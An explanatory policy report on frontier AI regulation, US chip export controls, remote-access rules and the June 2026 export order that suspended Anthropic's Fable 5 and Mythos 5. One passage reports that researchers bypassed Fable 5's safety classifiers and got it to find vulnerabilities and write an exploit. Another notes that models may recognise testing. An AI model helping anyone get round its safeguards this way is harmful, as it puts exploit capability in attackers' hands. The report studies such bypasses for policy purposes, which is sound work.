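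Two states could apply an index identically if both accepted the same published scores. But they would depend on a private institute's choice of benchmarks, and new results can change the scores of old models because the method estimates all scores together. When *Frontier Lag* repeated part of its analysis with a different index, two of its main findings kept the same direction. That is reassuring about broad trends, but a model one point above a legal threshold might fall below it on another index.

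Index points also mean little by themselves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. A legislator can picture an eight-hour task more easily than a score of 156. The index is less clear, but it can combine many kinds of test.

### Tests based on the developer

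Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law select which companies to regulate, instead of which models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

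Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some of the risks at an AI company don't come from any one model. A thief might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or the company might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. A company-wide rule can cover all of these, and it avoids most of the disputes over which operations to count. They also expect company spending to change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would have to update a spending threshold less often.

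*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, cautions against generic thresholds of this type. It cites DeepSeek as a small developer whose models can be influential and potentially risky. The warning applies most clearly to general measures of company size, such as revenue. Spending on AI research better indicates who is building frontier models, but the sample law would still not cover a skilled laboratory with a $300 million budget.

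Spending is also hard to compare across borders. Suppose a company spends $700 million on AI research at home and $500 million through a foreign subsidiary. If each state counts only the spending on its own territory, the company could fall below the threshold in both, even though it spends $1.2 billion in total. Cheap electricity or subsidised chips would also let a developer do more research before reaching the threshold.

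*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standards that would limit such gaming, apply consistently across jurisdictions and avoid discouraging safety work. If safety testing counted towards the $1 billion, a company just above that amount could escape the law by testing less.

States could also combine a spending test with rules on how companies use their chips, such as a limit on the share of compute they can use for research (see the later section on agreements to limit compute).

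### Layered rules

In a layered rule, compute or spending determines who must test a model, and the test results determine what else the developer must do. Heim and Koessler would use compute this way, and the California report likewise says compute should not be used alone.

Suppose a law requires a model to be tested if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP or if its developer spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous year. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the developer only has to publish the results. If they find a dangerous ability, the developer must protect the weights more strongly and limit who can use the model.

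| Hypothetical model | Training compute | Developer's yearly AI research spending | Testing required? | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's general model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $150 million | Yes, because of compute | Low | Publish the results |
| Large company's distilled model | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4 billion | Yes, because of spending | High | Protect the weights; limit access |
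| Small company's distilled model | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | $40 million | No | High | None |

This would be cheaper for the start-up than the EU's current rules, and it would catch a model that a compute threshold alone would miss. It would also remove the reason to avoid testing, since the duty to test doesn't depend on the result. Developers might still test half-heartedly, which is a reason to use independent evaluators.

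The small company's model would still not be covered. A regulator with the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission has, could cover it, and could use public benchmark scores to decide which models to examine. This would work only once the model was well enough known for someone to test it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines the layers differently because it aims to make a pause in AI development possible. It keeps compute as the main trigger, on the grounds that tests can't reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for, and uses test results to revise the compute threshold. If models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could do what once took 10^25, regulators would halve the threshold. A developer above the threshold could not gain an exemption by passing a test, so this design suits a cap better than the hypothetical law does.

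States could share the first layer of such a rule and keep their own duties for the second. A developer might then have to repeat the same tests in each country unless governments accepted one another's results.

### Making test results count abroad

Governments have taken some steps towards shared testing. AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, now CAISI, and the two began joint testing. AISI also published its testing software, which lets other institutes run the same test in the same way.

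In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In the first joint exercise, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how differences in method affected the results. Later exercises tested models in more languages and as agents. In May 2026, AISI agreed with Australia's institute to work on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. AISI also lists a joint statement by the UK and Germany in June 2026 on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

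Sharing methods and findings is easier than mutual recognition, which would require a regulator to accept a foreign result as proof that a developer had complied. The regulator would need to know which version of the model the institute tested, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how much time and computing power the institute had. For Zero Energy, the regulator would also have to decide how much the extra starting access mattered.

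Recognizing another country's test results would save a lot of work, since few countries could spend five months building a comparable range. But an institute may not want to share a test that contains dangerous technical detail, or that developers could use to train their models to pass. The other government would then have to trust a result it couldn't reproduce. Joint testing could avoid this problem, because officials from both countries can watch the same runs without either side handing over the whole test.

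States could begin by accepting only each other's positive results, which are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. If one institute showed that a model could break into hardened networks, every participating state would apply its own stricter duties. If the institute failed to show this, each state could still run its own tests. A government could abuse this arrangement to burden a rival's developers, so the other states might reasonably ask for a second institute to confirm the finding first.

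## How do states control who gets advanced chips?

A state whose companies make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, can require a licence to export them and refuse licences for sales to buyers it distrusts. The United States does this on the largest scale. It gives each chip a performance score and requires a licence to send high-scoring chips to China and some other countries. Since November 2026 it has also restricted Chinese companies from renting these chips abroad.

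### How a chip gets its score

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed but halves the bit length, so the score stays about the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the main threshold at 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times that. The older A100, at 312 trillion operations per second, scores 4,992, just above the threshold.

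A manufacturer could try to get around this threshold by selling four small chips instead of one large one. The 2023 rule therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still needs a licence if its performance density is at least 5.92.

Neither measure includes memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with the 2023 thresholds, and it scores only about 2,400. But it reads its memory faster than an H100, which makes it well suited to running models. Leaving out memory has become a more important weakness as developers get more of their gains from inference.

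### From the first controls to the Diffusion Framework

The first controls, in October 2022, blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) described. The controls covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips.

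CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds two mistakes in the 2022 design. Officials underestimated how far a developer could get by using more of the weaker chips, even very inefficiently. They also relied too much on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or make "configurable" so that the buyer could raise it later. The 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion. A compute cap built into hardware by limiting how fast chips communicate could have the same weaknesses.

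In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect refusal. Each country in the middle tier, which included most of the world, got a quota.

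The administration put the basic quota at about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. If these were H100s, their combined score would be

50,000 × 15,800 ≈ 790 million TPP.

At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 58 days. The quota would therefore have let a middle-tier country train a model at the American compute threshold, if it put all its chips into one cluster. But the quota would not have let the country keep up for long, since Colossus 2 alone now has thirty times that capacity.

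The Framework's official aim, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, was to preserve American leadership while keeping large clusters and the most advanced models from malicious actors. Supporters could point out that when controls cover only China, chips can still reach it through other countries, and that a quota limits how many any one country can pass on. Critics objected to limiting friendly countries' access to chips. The Framework put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and gave the other seventeen quotas, although all 27 share a single market, and the European Commission publicly complained.

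BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The Framework formally remained in effect until November 2026, which left companies unsure which parts still applied.

### Selling to China

US policy on direct chip sales to China has changed several times. The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and began to allow sales again that summer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed for sales of stronger chips. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

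Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify. A chip must also already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American customers will have enough supply.

Supporters of chip sales to China usually argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and deprive Huawei of customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* counters that the sales help China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. It adds that the policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce. Both effects of the sales are plausible, and which one matters more depends largely on how fast China could replace the chips with its own.

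### Why a barred buyer could rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one, because export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there. The company sends its data and code over the internet and gets back a trained model.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, when nobody was training frontier models on rented chips.

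Chinese companies used the gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented access to A100s through third parties. By 2026 the practice had become an industry, and *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons.

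In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips go. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary.

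### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule to close the gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS filed it on November 16, and it took effect three days later, before the public could comment. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

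#### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A significant volume means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

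The ownership test applies all the way up the chain of parent companies. For example, a Singaporean firm whose parent is registered in the Cayman Islands is covered if the company that owns both has its headquarters in Shanghai. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also check whether anyone in the listed countries owns any part of their customers or controls them, directly or indirectly.

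The licence requirement continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster note that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so installing the chips in a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement.

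Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among sites that work as one. The rule adds up "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work over a network. Suppose the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company rents H100s:

| What it rents | Total TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 in one data centre | 11.1 million | No |
| 1,000 in one data centre | 15.8 million | Yes |
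| 700 in each of two linked data centres | 22.1 million | Yes |
| 700 in each of two unrelated data centres | 11.1 million each | Apparently not |
| 1,000 to recommend products in an online shop | 15.8 million | No |

The last row reflects an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see. BIS considers them a smaller threat. A provider would have to make sure that a customer with this exemption was not training a language model on the same chips, which is hard to tell from outside.

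The threshold is low compared with those in AI laws. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year of 16-bit training, slightly less than Europe's threshold of 10^25. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A company could perform more operations in the same time by using 8-bit numbers or by renting chips at several unrelated sites, though renting at several sites would require it to combine the results over ordinary internet connections.

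Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". In BIS's text, the 90 days apply to these data centres, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as a period for pending chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

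#### The five countries

Exporters now generally need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore still equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there can't.

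BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require licences for their chips, lower their status in the export-control system, or blacklist the people and companies involved.

#### Chip factories

The rule also covers companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Without these restrictions, a Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might order its own from a factory in Taiwan.

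### Customer checks and pending bills

A cloud provider has to know who its customer is before it can follow these rules. It must identify the company that signs the contract, trace that company's ownership to the ultimate parent, add up the chips the corporate group rents across linked sites, and watch for changes. Resellers make this harder, because a provider may rent to a local firm that rents the same chips to someone else.

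The US government has tried before to make cloud providers check their customers. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* describes a 2024 proposal for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Under the Diffusion Framework, a provider whose customer might send a trained model abroad should ask about the customer's plans and apply for a licence if necessary, or risk liability for aiding a violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

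The main bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items directly. The act would also cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The November rule appears not to cover that case, because it attaches a condition to the export or transfer of a chip, and nobody has exported the rented chips.

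Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies will have to do more to verify customers and record individual transactions if the bill becomes law. A Senate version is pending. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the bill would probably hinder foreign adversaries, but warns that it would also limit AI development in the United States. The checks would burden every customer, and a determined evader may still be able to pass them by using a convincing front company.

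### Do the controls work?

Large numbers of restricted chips have reached Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Much of the renting was legal at the time, so the estimate reflects what the rules allowed as much as how well officials enforced them.

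SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on where AI chips go, counts only hardware inside China. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there account for more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical capacity. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be roughly a million H100s. That is about 7% of the world total of 15 million H100-equivalents, and more if many of the chips are newer and more efficient.

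Court cases document far less smuggling than the large estimates suggest. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) describes Taiwanese indictments involving 74 servers that reached China and 56 that the authorities stopped because of paperwork problems. At eight chips each, the 74 servers held about 600. Either most smuggling goes unprosecuted or the large estimates are too high, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

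#### Megaspeed

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald, and the US government suspects that it also smuggled some chips into China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A journalist at The Information, interviewed by Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, discusses a $7.5 billion gap in chips that points to other intermediaries.

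The smuggling remains an allegation. The case became a scandal in November, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls that month's BIS rule the first policy response to it. BIS presents the rule as a response to cloud computing in general, and the House had passed its bill ten months earlier, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

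#### China's own chips

Controls on chips matter less if China can make enough of its own. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well ahead of the 14 to 16 nanometre level to which the United States had tried to limit China. Making such chips in the numbers AI needs is harder. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports that the government wants 80% of the chips in a new network of data centres to be Chinese, but that limited local production could delay the network past its planned date of 2028.

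The controls seem to leave Chinese developers short of chips. Leong's guest says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the leading developers, now have money for more compute than they can get. Chinese open-weight models also lag behind the best American ones, which is consistent with a shortage but could have other causes. The controls have slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. A delay of months may be worthwhile for a government that wants time to prepare defences, but it would not be enough to enforce a cap on training.

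#### Early effects of the new rule

Businesses reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026; summarised in AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business as delayed or cancelled. Chinese companies may respond by training on the chips they have at home and renting chips abroad for inference. SemiAnalysis also expects further legislation. It supports some restrictions but has warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests.

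### What allied and affected states want

The United States needs the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to keep chipmaking machines and memory from China. It has used exemptions to persuade allies to cooperate. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that a December 2024 rule rewarded countries such as Japan and the Netherlands for adopting controls in line with American policy. This arrangement is the closest thing so far to an export-control club, although the United States writes most of the rules.

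Countries that host data centres want investment and have little reason of their own to turn away Chinese customers. The five now under licence requirements also lose ground to American cloud companies on their own territory. Before the rule came out, *Jensen is out but Nvidia chips still hard to control* (Chng, 2026), a commentary on a Singaporean technology site, argued that the flow of chips would stay hard to control until regulations caught up with reality. The case for tighter rules therefore has some support in the region, though from one commentator and not a government.

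The controls affect China most. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test China's fragile détente with the United States. That makes the two less likely to agree on shared limits, since each new restriction makes it harder for China to believe that the purpose is safety.

### Chips as a reward for joining a safety regime

Governments could also use access to chips to attract members to an agreement. Countries that accepted a shared compute threshold and inspections would get a reliable supply, and those that refused would get fewer chips or none. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons similarly get access to civilian nuclear technology.

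Some American rules already tie access to advanced chips to security conditions. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a faster route to chips for data centres that the government had approved in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that an operator might have to provide detailed information about its customers and security, and that the host country had to give assurances that the technology would be safe. The Diffusion Framework went further, aiming to give chips and models to places "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States.

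These conditions mostly concern theft and diversion. A country could meet all of them and still let its developers train a dangerous model without testing it. A safety regime would have to add duties such as reporting large training runs, evaluating the models, and admitting inspectors.

The idea is attractive because it gives countries without chip factories something in return for accepting limits. It also works without a world police force, because suppliers only have to stop delivering. A country that broke the rules would keep the chips it had, but its share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the share of a country cut off for two years would fall to about a seventh of what it was.

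The threat is limited because the two years in that calculation are long enough to complete many training runs. A country that already has a large stock of chips could do serious harm in that time. Suppliers would also need to know where the chips went after sale (see the later section on hidden data centres).

It is also unclear who would decide. Under a treaty, the United States would have to supply a country it distrusted as long as that country followed the rules. American policy has changed so often since 2022 that a potential member could reasonably doubt a ten-year supply promise. Binding commitments from several supplier countries would be more credible, but each country would give up some freedom to use chips in trade disputes. BIS uses that freedom when it threatens import restrictions in a rule about data centres.

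The offer is weakest for China, the country that matters most after the United States. China is building its own supply chain because it expects to stay excluded, and the more it succeeds, the less it will value American chips as a reward. If the national data-centre plan succeeds, an offer made while Chinese developers are short of compute would be more persuasive than one made after 2028. But Washington would have to give up much of what it now gains from the controls in exchange for limits that would also bind its own companies. The idea therefore looks more practical for bringing middle-sized countries into an agreement than for persuading the two largest powers to start one.

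## How do states control who may use frontier models?

A state can restrict who receives a model's weights, who may use the model remotely, or whether its developer may publish the weights. In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to specific frontier models for the first time. It barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Foreign access to the strongest American models still depends largely on case-by-case decisions by companies and officials.

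### Weights, remote access and publication

A developer can cut off a remote user but can't recall weights once someone else has them. Export law covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border, so it fits transfers of weights best. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which set the chip quotas described in the previous section, also required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this requirement covered the weights and not the models themselves. It had little practical effect because BIS did not enforce the Framework. The order of June 2026 named two models and used no compute threshold.

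### Deemed exports

US export rules also cover sharing controlled technology or source code inside the United States with foreign nationals who are not permanent residents. If a company in California shows such material to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and lawyers disagree about whether a model's answer counts as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Its deemed-export rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

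The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival collects enough of a model's answers to copy part of what it can do. The comparison with object code weakens this reply, as does the fact that most users ask far too few questions to copy anything. Another theory treats the answers as controlled technology. Just Security, a law and policy journal, gives the example of a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system, which is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. That theory could justify controlling particular answers, but it is a weak basis for barring foreigners from a whole model that mostly writes emails and ordinary code.

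BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing, covered in the previous section, also count against the government. Mayer Brown takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs new powers to regulate remote access.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards so that its users can look for weaknesses in their own software.

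Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The researchers' report reached the government.

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

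Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. One of the regulations he cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

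#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Press accounts suggest that officials feared the bypass would unlock the model's full cyber abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attacks. That would have been serious, because Fable 5 was available to the public and shared its weights with Mythos 5. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). The administration also says that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns.

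In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for stopping an export at once when officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, and settling the technical argument afterwards. Customers lose some weeks of service if the suspension proves mistaken, but attackers could use the model if officials wrongly delay.

Anthropic disputed the facts the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It warned that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases, because no company can yet make a model that nobody can trick. But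 it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

In a later statement, on June 30, Anthropic reported tests in which three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check them easily. The government has not published evidence of anything worse. If Anthropic's account is complete, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the order kept from them.

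#### Partial release and lifting

On June 23 an American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Three days later, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

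The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the worldwide shutdown is harder to justify.

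Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS can limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary programme for early access. The June order's most lasting effect may therefore be to push developers to give the government early access so that it doesn't block their releases.

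### How customers and allies reacted

Customers had to find out where they were using the models. A company might have built Fable 5 into a sales tool or coding system that sent it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such connections and work out which foreign employees or contractors could use the models through them.

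Foreign politicians saw a broader risk in depending on the United States. TechYes reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown showed the risk of relying on a single partner for crucial resources such as AI. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists calls for European AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders.

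Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading experts thought the order had weakened the allies' shared defences, though trust between their cybersecurity communities held up. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the order also conflicted with the administration's policy of encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. A foreign government choosing a supplier now has to consider that Washington might switch off the service at short notice.

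### What a rule on access would have to settle

#### Nationality, location or employer

Suppose a New York bank has three employees who want to use a restricted model: a French citizen with US permanent residence and a Canadian on a work visa, both in New York, and an American in London. A nationality rule that exempts permanent residents would bar only the Canadian, while a location rule would bar only the American. The June order covered foreign nationals everywhere and also restricted sending the models abroad, so the Canadian would have lost access and the American's position would have been unclear.

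Location is easier to check than nationality, because an internet address roughly indicates where a user is, although users can disguise it. Checking nationality requires identity documents, which most online services never collect, and is even harder when the developer's direct customer is another company's software.

The partial release on June 26 avoided both problems by approving organisations along with their staff. If the bank had been on the list, all three employees could apparently have used Mythos 5. This works for a few hundred vetted customers but would be impractical for a public model like Fable 5, which has far too many users to approve this way.

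#### Evidence and comparable models

Because anyone can find some flaw in any model's safeguards, a rule has to distinguish flaws that matter from those that don't. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
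- how easily someone can find or obtain it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the others, since the prompt seems to have been simple. The overall score would depend on how the scale weighted each criterion. The developers designing the scale have a commercial interest in keeping their models available. A government could adopt the criteria and set the weights itself.

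The first criterion is also relevant to how the government treats rival companies. The June order did not cover GPT-5.5, although Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. But on June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who the partners were. Both companies faced restrictions, though only Anthropic's came through a legal order.

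A published standard would make such differences easier to judge. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that concern it and list them in an existing category for newly controlled technologies. Every developer could then compare its model with the same description.

#### Notice, appeal and lifting

Anthropic did not get enough notice for its customers to prepare. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. The restrictions applied "until further notice". When Lutnick relaxed them, he credited Anthropic with progress but did not explain what had resolved the concern.

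A customer could sue, but a court usually needs more than 18 days to settle a new legal question. A rule could allow an immediate suspension in an emergency and make it expire after, say, ten days unless officials gave the developer written evidence and an independent panel agreed to an extension. The rule could also state in advance what the developer must fix. The federal licensing bills described earlier would give the government clearer powers to block a model, but whether companies and allies could rely on access would depend on these procedures.

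### Staged access

A developer can release a powerful model to vetted users before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic is planning a similar approach for biology. Fable 5 redirects requests on subjects such as virology to another Anthropic model, Opus 5, but Anthropic wants to let vetted researchers use Fable's full abilities.

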